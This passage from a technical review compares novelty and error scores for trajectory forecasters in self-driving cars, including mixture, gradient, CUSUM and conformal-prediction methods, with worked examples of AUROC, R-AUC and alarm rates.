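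| Deep Imitative Model, one network | 51.8% | 1.62 m | 0.458 | 0.28 |
| Deep Imitative Model, five networks | 50.9% | 1.49 m | 0.411 | 0.28 |
| Second-placed entry, SNGP | 54.0% | 1.33 m | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Winning entry, error regression | 53.1% | 1.85 m | 0.455 | 0.25 |
| HiVT*, mixture and error regression | 56.8% | 1.07 m | 0.232 | 0.22 |

The best earlier R-AUC, 0.258, came from five behavioural-cloning networks. HiVT* with error regression lowered it by 10%. Its forecasts were almost equally accurate, so the improvement mostly reflects a better ranking. The winning entry does poorly in this table partly because its score was trained to predict NLL, not weighted ADE.

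Wiederer and colleagues report an AUROC 2.8 percentage points higher than the best earlier entry. Part of the gain comes from their forecaster, since averaging path confidences on HiVT* already reached 54.6%. The mixture raised that score by 2.2 points.

They also trained a variant whose forecasts have a fixed spread of one metre, as the competition's cNLL assumes. With this variant's encoder, the mixture's AUROC was 59.3%, 2.5 points higher than with the previous encoder. That increase is slightly larger than the mixture's earlier gain over the simple average, but the researchers do not explain it and give no error bars, so it may be partly chance. The variant had the best R-AUC on cNLL, 2.21 compared with 2.57 for the competition's winner. But its mean cNLL was 24% lower, so more accurate forecasts explain the gain better than more informative error scores do.

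### How much a 56.8% AUROC detects

An AUROC of 56.8% is too low for a useful alarm. If the novelty scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to go off for 5% of familiar road users would go off for only about 8% of those in new cities. With an AUROC of 59.3%, it would go off for about 9%. De Vita and colleagues later reached 71.0% using gradients on the same encoder, so the features contain information about the shift that the mixture does not use.

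The crossed result is also partly a product of the benchmark. HiVT*'s forecasts were only about 20% worse in the new cities, so by the earlier estimate, even a perfect ranking of its errors would give an AUROC of roughly 54%. Error regression's 52.3% is close to that limit. Its low AUROC therefore reflects how seldom new cities and large errors coincide on Shifts, and error scores may still detect other kinds of novelty. If a shift made forecasts five times worse, a good error score would detect it easily.

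Recognising the new cities perfectly would close only about 5% of the gap in R-AUC, yet the mixture closed 28% while barely recognising them. It must find most errors through differences among scenes within each group, where rare situations tend to be harder to forecast than common ones. The mixture is therefore not a pure measure of novelty as the Shifts labels define it, because it also gives some weight to rare scenes in Moscow, such as a car reversing. A planner would probably want to know about such scenes.

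Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar crossed pattern with photographs. The Mahalanobis score, which they had tuned on the same kind of distortion used in the test, was the best at detecting distorted images, but it could not be used to identify the familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. They suggest pairing two specialised scores instead of splitting one estimate in two. However, a related method without that tuning, which combines spectral normalization with a density model of the features, was the worst at detecting the distorted images, with an AUROC of 67.5%, so density in feature space is not a reliable novelty score in general.

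### What an error score contains

It is tempting to treat the mixture as the epistemic estimate and error regression as the aleatoric one. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, show why the second half of that is wrong. Suppose a road user's true position varies around an average $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the model predicts $f(x)$. The expected squared error is

$$R(x)=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\left(f(x)-\mu(x)\right)^2}_{\text{excess}}$$

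At one junction, drivers may vary by 2 metres around a forecast that is correct on average, which gives an expected squared error of 4. At another, they may vary by only 1 metre around a point that the forecast misses by 1.7 metres, which also gives about 4. An error network learns to output about 4 at both junctions, although more data or a better forecasting network could reduce the error only at the second.

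Lahlou and colleagues propose subtracting a separate estimate of $\sigma^2$ from the predicted error and using the remainder as epistemic uncertainty. The remainder includes errors caused by an unsuitable type of model, which an ensemble can miss. Without an estimate of $\sigma^2$, the predicted error is only an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty. In traffic, the subtraction would be hard to do well because ensembles' aleatoric estimates also rise in unfamiliar scenes.

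The error network learned from Moscow, so nothing guarantees that its predictions hold elsewhere. Wiederer and colleagues report its R-AUC separately for familiar and shifted scenes:

| Score on HiVT* | R-AUC, familiar | R-AUC, shifted | Ratio to mean error, familiar | Ratio to mean error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error regression | 0.222 | 0.272 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| NLL under the forecaster's own mixture | 0.232 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 0.237 |
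| SNGP variance | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.245 | 0.256 |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.423 | 0.374 |

Error regression's R-AUC was 23% higher in the new cities, but the forecasts were also 20% worse there, and R-AUC rises with the error even when the ranking is equally good. Divided by the mean error, R-AUC was only about 2% worse. This correction is approximate because the best possible R-AUC depends on how the errors are distributed, and Wiederer and colleagues give the perfect score only for all scenes together.

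Still, error regression seems to have kept working in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and declined less than the forecaster's own likelihood. These are mild shifts in which most cars behave much as they do in Moscow. The larger drop at the Bulgarian junction shows that error scores can get worse when the road layout and traffic differ more. R-AUC also does not depend on the scale of the predicted errors, so it would not reveal an error network that consistently underestimated errors in a new city.

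### Whether a planner needs one score or two

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should look for wrong predictions rather than novelty, which is only a proxy for them. They object that novelty is much harder to define than an incorrect label because it has no clear boundary. For example, doubling the brightness of photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, but it is unclear whether such photographs count as out-of-distribution.

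They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, in 54 combinations of dataset and network. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes, because those mistakes were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were merely brighter, blurred or otherwise altered, it also rejected many correct predictions. The best monitor for detecting novelty was not always the best for detecting mistakes.

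The argument is even stronger for forecasting, because a forecaster can be right in a city it has never seen. HiVT*'s average errors on Shifts imply that about 77% of the total weighted ADE comes from Moscow, and would remain even if a perfect novelty detector rejected every forecast from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticises methods that detect shifts without considering whether the shifts harm performance, because these methods raise many false alarms.

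Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, narrow the target further to prediction failures that harm the vehicle's own plan. They therefore measure how each prediction error affects the planner's cost. If a car behind a barrier turns left instead of right, the forecast may be off by 12 metres without affecting the vehicle, while a 1-metre error for a cyclist in the next lane could cause a collision. Ordinary error regression would rank the 12-metre error as more serious.

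Several safety authorities, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, nevertheless stress the need for novelty detection, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft with cameras. Their concern is reasonable because developers can measure errors only in situations that have already occurred, so no test results support a low error score for an entirely new situation.

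A novelty score helps a planner choose its next manoeuvre if it shows where the planner underestimates the expected harm of relying on a forecast. A planner that knew the true expected harm would not need the score for this choice. Wiederer and colleagues did not test whether novelty scores reveal such underestimates. A direct test would compare actual and predicted errors for the road users with the highest novelty scores. If the actual errors were consistently larger, the planner should trust the predicted errors less when novelty is high. Otherwise, the novelty score would add little to safety on the road, even if its AUROC were high.

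Novelty and predicted error could also be combined into one score. Lahlou and colleagues give their error predictor the density of the training data around an input as an extra feature, so it can learn how much error to expect when density is low. One could try this on the Shifts development set, which has 9,569 shifted scenes with known outcomes. The score would then rise with novelty only to the extent that novelty had made forecasts worse in those scenes. If neither the training set nor the development set contained a towed pickup, there would still be no evidence of how much error to expect for one.

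Even with a reliable combined score, developers would need a novelty score to choose which recordings to add to the training data. Selecting recordings by expected error, like selecting them by total entropy, would keep adding familiar but ambiguous scenes.

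## Detecting novelty from gradients

The Gaussian mixture that Wiederer and colleagues fitted to the encoder's features had an AUROC of only 56.8% on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0% with the same frozen encoder by using gradients. The gradient of a loss, which developers normally use to train a network, shows which changes to the network's internal numbers would reduce the loss fastest and how steeply it would fall. De Vita and colleagues expected a trained network to need little adjustment for a familiar scene and more for an unfamiliar one, so they used the gradient's size as a novelty score.

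### Forecasting the later half of the past

A gradient requires a loss, and the usual loss compares the forecast with the road user's true future, which is unknown when the vehicle makes the forecast. De Vita and colleagues therefore use a task whose answer is already known: forecasting the later half of the observed track from the earlier half. A second decoder learns this task, while the original forecaster stays as it was. On Shifts, the procedure for each road user is:

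1. Split the 25 observed positions into the first 12 and the last 13.
2. Stretch each half to 25 positions by interpolation, because the networks expect that length.
3. Pass the stretched first half and the surrounding scene through the frozen encoder to get a feature vector.
4. Use the second decoder to turn the features into a Gaussian mixture over the stretched second half.
5. Calculate the negative log-likelihood of the real second half.
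6. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to $h$, the vector that enters the decoder's last layer. The length of the gradient is the novelty score.

In symbols,

$$S=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{past}}}{\partial h}\right\rVert_2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{past}}=-\log\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\mathcal N\left(y_{\text{late}};\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k\right)$$

where $y_{\text{late}}$ is the stretched second half of the track. The decoder trains on familiar scenes by minimising $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$. On the road, no weights change.

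Stretching makes every vehicle appear to move at about half its real speed. The second decoder can adapt to this because it trains on stretched tracks, but the encoder was trained on tracks at normal speed. The encoder also has to run again on the stretched track, so the method roughly doubles the computation needed for forecasting.

The score can reflect only what was already unusual in the past five seconds. If a car has waited at the T-junction the whole time, both halves of its track are stationary, whichever way it turns next. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix might also get a low score, because its later movement may have been easy to predict from its earlier movement.

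### Gradients and loss values on Shifts

De Vita and colleagues also trained two autoencoders, one to reproduce the whole past track and the other to fill in a randomly hidden half of it. The table shows how well the loss and three versions of the gradient separated new cities from Moscow, measured by AUROC:

| Task | Loss | Gradient at the last layer's input | Gradient at the encoder's features | Gradient for all weights |
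|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the whole track | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in a hidden half | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecast the later half | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The main result is reported as 71.0% and this run as 71.3%. The high score requires both the forecasting task and the gradient at the last layer. The forecasting loss detects new cities no better than guessing, so the decoder does not simply forecast worse there. The score is about 12 points above the best earlier figure on Shifts, 59.3%, which came from the mixture with a fixed-spread forecaster.

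### Why the gradient may work when the loss does not

De Vita and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient containing information about the network's internal state as well as its loss. The following calculation, which is not theirs, suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the decoder predicts one coordinate with a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the centre $\mu$ misses the true position by $e$. Leaving out a constant,

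$$\mathcal L=\ln\sigma+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mu}\right|=\frac{|e|}{\sigma^2}$$

| Forecast | Miss | Predicted standard deviation | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.19 | 2 |
| Wide | 2 m | 2 m | 1.19 | 0.5 |
| Too narrow | 2 m | 0.5 m | 7.31 | 8 |
| Parked car | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | −3.41 | 50 |

The wide forecast has a higher loss than the narrow one, but the narrow one's gradient is four times as large. Gradient scores are therefore higher for confident misses than for ambiguous scenes. This matters on Shifts because ordinary uncertainty about a driver's speed can hide signs of novelty in the loss, as it did in the ensemble's likelihood score, whereas it lowers the gradient score.

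Doubt about which way a car will turn also has little effect on the gradient's size. The gradient for the raw score behind a mode's probability is the difference between that probability before and after the true path is known, so its size is at most 1. If the decoder gives a left and a right turn 50% each and the car turns left, the difference is 0.5 for each mode.

The autoencoder results fit this explanation. The autoencoders train on squared error, whose gradient at the output is proportional to the reconstruction error and isn't divided by a variance. Their last-layer gradients should therefore rank scenes much as their losses do, and both score close to 50%. Retraining the forecasting decoder with a fixed spread would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, most of the gradients' advantage over the loss should disappear.

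Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, analyse the same gradient as a problem in training. The gradient is divided by the variance, so a network learns little from examples for which it predicts a wide spread. In one test, a network trained with negative log-likelihood still fitted a simple wave badly after ten million updates, while one trained with squared error fitted it well after 100,000. In a dataset of moving objects, the neglected examples were the most important ones because they involved physical interactions. If the second decoder learned in the same way, it might predict a wide spread for rare interactions between vehicles, which would then get low novelty scores.

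The parked car in the table shows another weakness. If real misses are typically $r$ times the predicted spread, the typical gradient is $r/\sigma$. This gradient rises when the decoder is overconfident, which is useful, but also when the forecast is precise. A city with more parked cars or slightly noisier tracks could therefore get higher scores without containing anything a planner should worry about. Comparing only vehicles of similar speed would show how much this effect contributes to the 71%.

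### Whether the score needs a gradient at all

Researchers used gradients to find unfamiliar images before anyone applied them to traffic. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, a score that measures the size of the gradient of the difference between a classifier's probabilities and an even split across all classes. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 86.3% on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for the best score based on outputs alone. Gradients from the last layer worked best, as they did in traffic.

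The gradients were larger for familiar images because the network's predictions for them were more confident, and so further from an even split. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target instead, familiar images had smaller gradients. De Vita and colleagues cite this work as showing that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients, the reverse of its main result. Whether a large gradient indicates novelty depends on the loss, so a developer has to check this for each new task.

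Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that the gradient is unnecessary. GradNorm equals the size of the features entering the last layer multiplied by a measure of how uneven the class probabilities are, and both can be computed without gradients. On six small image tasks, the unevenness measure alone averaged 93.5%, against 92.6% for the best gradient score. On ImageNet, feature size multiplied by another simple output measure reached 87.9%. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) found gradients better than activations or loss values at separating unfamiliar images, but a simple combination of features and outputs might still do as well.

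The objection probably applies to traffic too. De Vita and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the last layer's input, not its weights, so feature size does not enter the formula directly. If the last layer is linear, as it usually is, the score depends only on the misses, the predicted spreads, the mode probabilities and a fixed set of weights. A developer could calculate it without backpropagation, and the ratio of miss to variance alone might detect new cities just as well. De Vita and colleagues compared their score with the loss but not with this ratio.

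More recent work on robots also suggests that the raw size of an error is a poor sign of novelty. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) studies a planner whose frozen network predicts what the robot will observe next. The size of the prediction error detected the weakest shifts with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. The best score in all seven settings measured the error only along the directions in which small shifts move it.

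### What an AUROC of 71% means in use

If the scores of familiar and shifted road users again follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm with an AUROC of $A$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$ catches this share of the shifted ones:

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)+\Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUROC | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms needed to catch half | False alarms needed to catch 90% |
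|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.8% (Gaussian mixture) | 2% | 8% | 40% | 85% |
| 71.0% (gradient) | 6% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| 96.1% | 57% | 80% | 0.6% | 11% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the gradient score catches more than twice as many shifted road users as the mixture, but it still misses four out of five. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 71% means the curves for familiar and shifted scenes share about 70% of their area, although De Vita and colleagues describe the gradients as clearly separated. Real gradients may have long tails, which would change these figures most at low false-alarm rates.

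An alarm is even less useful when novelty is rare. If 1% of road users are unfamiliar and the alarm goes off for 5% of the familiar ones, about 96% of alarms will be false. Scenes contain an average of 14.5 vehicles to forecast, so if their scores were independent, about half of all familiar scenes would contain at least one false alarm. That is too often for the car to brake or call for human help at every alarm.

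The same score is more useful for choosing recordings to add to the training data. About 4% of the flagged road users would be unfamiliar, compared with 1% of those picked at random, so an engineer would find nearly four times as many. With the mixture, the engineer would find only about 1.6 times as many as by picking at random. These estimates count every road user from a shifted scene as unfamiliar, but the city labels in Shifts are an imperfect guide to novelty.

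### Smaller gradients for unfamiliar manoeuvres on Argoverse

De Vita and colleagues used the original HiVT for the Argoverse tests, which leave one kind of movement out of the training data. This model predicts three seconds of movement from two observed seconds. They tested the score on the full validation set and, for comparison, applied three standard outlier detectors to HiVT's features.

| Removed from training | Gradient score | Best outlier detector |
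|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Speeds above the median | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The gradient score was the best in all three tests, but the labels don't exactly match the test names. De Vita and colleagues measure turning by summing the cross products of successive steps, which gives left turns a positive total. In the right-turn test, their stated rule removes every track with a total below 1, which would include straight driving as well as right turns. The total also grows with the square of the speed. A 90-degree left turn at 5 metres a second totals about 0.4, so the rule would remove it too, while the same turn at 9 metres a second would stay. The score may therefore be detecting straight or slow driving as much as turns.

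The speed test is also easier than it looks, because speed can be measured directly from the observed track. A rule that does only that would probably score above 79.2% at separating the two groups.

The more serious problem is that unfamiliar road users on Argoverse often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of the result on Shifts. If a high score always meant novelty, this would push the AUROC below 50%. De Vita and colleagues do not explain how they set the direction of the score. If they reversed it after seeing which group had the smaller gradients, the results show that the gradient contains information about novelty, but a vehicle could not use it without knowing the direction beforehand. Flagging both unusually large and unusually small gradients would avoid choosing a direction, but for an AUROC of 71% and 5% false alarms, it would catch about 12% of unfamiliar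 road users instead of 19%.

De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge, ending with a high loss, because they had removed so many tracks. They also report that results varied more between repeated runs than they did on Shifts, but give no figures. They consider the score less robust here.

Division by the variance may be another reason. The gradient shrinks when the decoder responds to an unfamiliar manoeuvre with a suitably wide forecast. This would affect fast vehicles most, since their positions are harder to predict to within half a metre. The effect could be stronger if the second decoder kept HiVT's usual outputs. HiVT predicts Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak than bell curves, and its loss for each coordinate is $\log(2b)+|e|/b$, where $b$ is the predicted scale and $e$ is the error, as *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for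 Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes. The gradient with respect to the centre then has size $1/b$ regardless of the error, so a wider forecast always gives a smaller gradient. De Vita and colleagues describe their second decoder as a Gaussian mixture but also say that it has the same architecture as the forecaster's, so it is unclear which loss they used on Argoverse.

On either account, whether the score rises or falls for unfamiliar movement depends on how the decoder responds. If its prediction is confident but wrong, the gradient is large. If it becomes less certain, the gradient may be smaller than for an ordinary car keeping to its lane.

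### Warning of collisions in a simulator

The score performed best in Highway, a simple driving simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning for each of three tasks: merging, crossing an intersection and driving through a roundabout. They recorded 10,000 collision-free runs and trained an encoder and a decoder to forecast the last five steps of each observed track. They then tested the score on 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision, measuring it one second before impact in the collision runs.

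| Score | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Autoencoder with hidden steps | 99.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% |

An isolation forest is an outlier detector that measures how few random splits separate one example from the rest. Merging was so easy that every method nearly solved it. The intersection is the most informative test because the gradient score was 28 points above the next best.

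A warning one second before a collision is useful at low speeds. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 10 metres in that time, and needs roughly 6 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. In one roundabout example, however, the score peaked only 0.8 seconds before the collision. Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for the driving policy.

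These collisions depart much further from the training data than a dry street in Tel Aviv does, since the decoder was trained only on safe runs. De Vita and colleagues do not say when they took the score in the safe runs. If it was usually at a different stage of the manoeuvre, the car's position could have helped separate the two groups.

The balanced test set also obscures how common false alarms would be when collisions are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a collision. With an AUROC of 96.1% and a threshold that flags 5% of safe runs, the score would flag about 80 of the 100 collisions in 100,000 runs, along with almost 5,000 safe runs. A vehicle that checked the score five times a second would have many more chances to raise a false alarm during each run.

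### No test against forecast error

De Vita and colleagues report only AUROC, so their results do not show whether the score ranks forecasts by error. It may not, because when a decoder's spread matches its typical error, the gradient shrinks as the spread grows, even though the expected error rises. If vehicles whose past is hard to forecast also tend to have unpredictable futures, the score could rank some groups of road users in the wrong order, and might then do worse on R-AUC than a random order.

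Gradients can rank errors well in other tasks. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) uses them to find errors in distances estimated from a single camera image. The true distances are unknown, so this method also needs a substitute for them. It estimates the distances again from a mirrored copy of the image, flips the result back, and uses the squared difference between the two estimates as the loss. For one network on driving images, the gradient closed 84% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking of errors, measured by root mean squared error. A standard method that uses the difference between the two estimates directly, without a gradient, closed about 13%.

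That network predicted no variance, so dividing by variance cannot be the only way gradients help. For networks that do predict variance, Hornauer and colleagues add it to the loss, so high variance can raise the score, whereas in the track decoder it tends to lower the score. The success with depth estimates is therefore weak evidence that De Vita and colleagues' score would rank trajectory errors.

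A developer could settle the question on Shifts by computing R-AUC for both the gradient score and error regression on the same forecasts. Navarro and colleagues' splits by road layout and safety relevance would provide a second test. Each leaves out only about 15% of the scenes, so training should be less likely to fail than it was on the reduced Argoverse data. If the gradients of unfamiliar scenes were larger on one split and smaller on another, a fixed alarm threshold would be unsafe even where the AUROC looked good.

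## Monitoring forecasts over time and bounding their error

The scores described so far rate each scene by itself, but a vehicle can also compare its recent forecasts with what happened. Five seconds after predicting a car's path, it has seen where the car went. A run of moderately large errors suggests that conditions have changed, though a single large error may be chance. Developers can also use recorded errors in a method called conformal prediction, which draws a region that should contain a road user's true position at a chosen rate.

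### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the start of an OOD situation as a change in the distribution of forecast errors. They detect it with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which statisticians developed for factory quality control. For each error $e_t$, the rule compares its likelihood under the distribution $g$ expected after a change with its likelihood under the familiar distribution $f$:

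$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The sum can't fall below zero, so an hour of accurate forecasts does not delay the next alarm.

Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar traffic and 2 metres in unfamiliar traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.71 metres in both. Each error then adds $2(e_t-1.5)$ to the sum. In this invented run, the threshold is 5 and the traffic changes just before the fourth forecast:

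| Forecast | Error (m) | Evidence added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | +0.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | +2.0 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 2.2 | +1.4 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No single error here would justify an alarm. The largest is 2.5 metres, and errors that large occur in familiar traffic about once in 59 forecasts, or every 12 seconds at five forecasts a second.

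### Delay against false alarms

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Setting the threshold $b$ to $-\ln\alpha$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per forecast, and the average delay is then roughly $b/D$. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $g$ from $f$, the average evidence that one unfamiliar error adds.

In the example, $D$ is 1, so a threshold of 5 gives a delay of about five forecasts and, on average, at most one false alarm per 148 forecasts. Limiting false alarms to one an hour, or one per 18,000 forecasts, requires a threshold of 9.8, which raises the delay to about ten forecasts. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If unfamiliar errors averaged 1.5 metres instead of 2, $D$ would fall to 0.25 and the delay would be four times as long.

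These formulas assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful in traffic. Two five-second forecasts for the same car, made a fifth of a second apart, cover almost the same stretch of road. One unexpected stop can make 25 forecasts in a row wrong, and a monitor that counts these as 25 independent errors will raise far more false alarms than the formulas predict.

The rule also requires a guess at $g$, since nobody knows in advance how large the errors will be in an unfamiliar situation. Guo and colleagues suggest assuming that the familiar distribution shifts up by a small fixed amount. In their test, where the actual shift was 2.5, assuming a shift of 1 worked, but assuming 5 or 10 made the monitor miss the change.

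Tests of CUSUM used two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA, with recordings from ApolloScape (Beijing streets), NGSIM (US motorways) and nuScenes. Every method was set to the same false-alarm rate. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, CUSUM took an average of 3 steps to detect a change when it had an accurate description of both distributions, and 8 when it approximated each with one bell curve. A test based on a moving average took 15.

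### Separate baselines for easy and difficult traffic

A single familiar distribution is a poor description of a drive that goes from a motorway into a city centre. Errors rise in the city even if the forecaster has trained on thousands of such streets. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that familiar errors fall into two groups, a low-error mode and a high-error mode. (These error modes are unrelated to the modes of a forecast.) The high-error mode accounted for the following shares:

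| Forecaster | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 5.9% | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| FQA | 19.2% | 39.8% | 42.3% |

Both forecasters predict only one path per vehicle, which may explain part of this. If the car at the T-junction turns left and the predicted path goes right, the error is large even though the situation is ordinary. A forecaster that predicts both turns could be monitored by its negative log-likelihood, which would be about the same whichever way the car went.

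Guo and Su's monitor keeps a separate sum for each error mode. After each new error, it does the following:

1. It works out which mode the error more likely belongs to.
2. It updates that mode's threshold from the spread of recent errors in the mode, up to 50 of them.
3. It compares the error with the familiar distribution for that mode alone, and adds the evidence to that mode's sum.
4. It raises an alarm if the sum has reached the threshold.

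The threshold for mode $m$, before smoothing over time, is

$$h_m=\frac{2}{(r_m\sigma_m)^2}\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the mode's errors, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the target rates for false and missed alarms, and $r_m$ is 0.5 for the low-error mode and 0.3 for the high-error one. One might expect a higher threshold in difficult traffic, but the formula can give a lower one. If high-error forecasts vary three times as much, their threshold is less than a third of the other, given the same target rates. The tolerance for difficult traffic comes from step 3, because a 4-metre error is unremarkable among other high errors and adds little evidence.

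Guo and Su compared this monitor with ordinary CUSUM on 5,000 simulated sequences for each of four patterns of switching between the modes:

| Switching between error modes | Delay in steps, ordinary | Delay in steps, mode-aware | Steps between false alarms, ordinary | Steps between false alarms, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the current mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
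| Arbitrary | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Independent at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

Guo and Su consider the second and third patterns the most realistic, and the gain is largest for those two. Even so, 2,200 steps at two forecasts a second is only about 19 minutes, so a vehicle would need to respond mildly to most alarms.

These results assume that the monitor has the true OOD error distribution. In another test, replacing it with an assumed shift lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 3.5%. (By the paper's definition, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps, so this test probably used a different threshold or measure.)

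### Novelty that resembles difficult traffic

The monitor infers the error mode from the error itself, so it can misclassify a novel situation as a familiar but difficult one. Suppose errors in the high-error mode average 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the monitor is set to detect a shift of 1 metre. On an empty road, where errors are usually about 1 metre, its forecasts for an unfamiliar vehicle start to be wrong by 4 metres. The monitor assigns these errors to the high-error mode, where each one lowers the sum by 0.5, so it never raises an alarm. Guo and Su found that the number of road users, their speeds and the map did not reliably indicate which error mode was active, so adding this information may not prevent the misclassification.

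Guo and Su (2026) partly address this in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* by comparing pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from familiar driving, so an unusually long series of high errors also counts as a change. Their method's AUROC was 93% on NGSIM, 89% on nuScenes and 84% on ApolloScape, compared with 88%, 82% and 77% for the 2025 monitor. However, the algorithm collects errors in blocks of 50, and each block takes 25 seconds at two forecasts a second. The reported average delay of 17.5 steps is hard to reconcile with blocks of this length unless they overlap.

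The evidence for all three monitors is weak in the same way, because the OOD data came from recorded tracks altered slightly to make the forecasts fail. In the 2026 tests, shifts averaging half a metre raised the average displacement error by 148%. These tests show that a monitor can detect failing forecasts, whatever the cause, but they include no real roundabouts, snowstorms or towed pickups. A monitor should raise no alarm in a new city where the forecasts stay accurate. That suits a planner, but it makes the alarm a poor guide to which recordings are novel.

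### Waiting for the outcome

A vehicle can calculate the full error of a forecast only after the predicted period has passed. That period was 6 steps on ApolloScape, 12 on nuScenes and 25 on NGSIM. In one ApolloScape example from Guo and colleagues, the tracks changed at step 490 and the sum passed its threshold at step 504. ApolloScape has two frames a second, so if the steps are consecutive frames, the delay was 7 seconds, plus 3 more to observe the last outcome. A car travelling at 10 metres a second would have covered 100 metres in those 10 seconds.

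The monitor therefore cannot help with a vehicle that comes into view two seconds before a possible collision, or with the first turn of the car waiting at the T-junction. Checking only the first second of each forecast would shorten the wait, but early errors are small and provide less evidence. CUSUM suits lasting conditions, such as heavy snow, a misaligned sensor or a city with different driving habits. For a first encounter, the planner still needs a novelty score computed before the outcome is known. Sharing alarms across a fleet could help with repeated encounters like the one in Phoenix, where a second Waymo car hit the same towed pickup several minutes after the first.

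### Turning past errors into a region

Conformal prediction gives the planner a region around each predicted position. The developer collects $n$ forecast errors from scenes that the forecaster did not train on, sorts them, and uses the one with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the region's radius, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses.

For example, nine forecasts missed a car's position three seconds ahead by 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 5.2 metres. For 80% coverage the rank is 8, so the circle around the forecast position has a radius of 2.0 metres. If the next scene comes from the same mix as these nine, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten errors, so it has at least an 80% chance of being within 2.0 metres. This works for any forecaster and any shape of error distribution. But 90% coverage requires the ninth error,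 5.2 metres, which makes the circle's area almost seven times as large.

The guarantee fails when the new scenes are not comparable. If errors doubled at an unfamiliar junction, only five of the nine would fit within the 2.0-metre radius, so coverage would be roughly 56%. The guarantee also holds only on average across scenes. A method that covers the truth always on straight roads but only half the time at junctions reaches 90% overall if junctions make up a fifth of the scenes.

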